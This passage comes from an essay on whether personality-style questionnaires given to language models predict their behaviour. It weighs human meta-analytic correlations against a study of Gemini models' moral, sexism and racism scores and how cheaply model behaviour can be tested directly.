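Defenders of these tests can reply that the tests don't predict people's behaviour very well either. In 1995 Stephen Kraus combined 88 studies and found an average correlation of 0.38 between people's attitudes and their later behaviour. A 2016 meta-analysis of 76 studies of children, by Kana Imuta and colleagues, found a correlation of 0.19 between theory of mind and helping, sharing and similar behaviour. In 2011 Anne-Kathrin Fett and colleagues reported a higher correlation, 0.48, between theory of mind and everyday functioning in people with schizophrenia and related disorders.

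These correlations are modest. At a correlation of 0.19, the child with the higher theory of mind score is also the more helpful one in about 56% of randomly chosen pairs. The figure is 62% at 0.38 and 66% at 0.48. Imperfect predictions of a model's behaviour are therefore not, on their own, a reason to reject a test.

The reply explains the morality results better than the sexism and racism results. With only 16 models, a study would find no significant correlation about 70% of the time even if the true correlation were 0.38. The weak correlations Jung and colleagues found between moral scores and advice therefore don't show that the questionnaire works worse in models than in people. Their negative correlations for sexism and racism are harder to explain this way, because a test that predicts behaviour modestly should rarely rank models in the wrong order. In people, as Jung and colleagues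 note, higher sexism scores go with harsher ratings of female job applicants.

An imperfect predictor is also less useful for models than for people. Following a person around for months to see how they treat others is expensive and intrusive, so a questionnaire that has a correlation of 0.38 with behaviour can be worth having. Jung and colleagues spent about $59 on all the answers, letters, recommendations and advice from their two Gemini models. Someone who wants to know whether a model writes sexist letters can ask it for a few hundred and read them. A test score would be more useful for situations that nobody has thought to try, but showing that it predicts behaviour there would require many more tasks than the one per trait that Jung and colleagues used.
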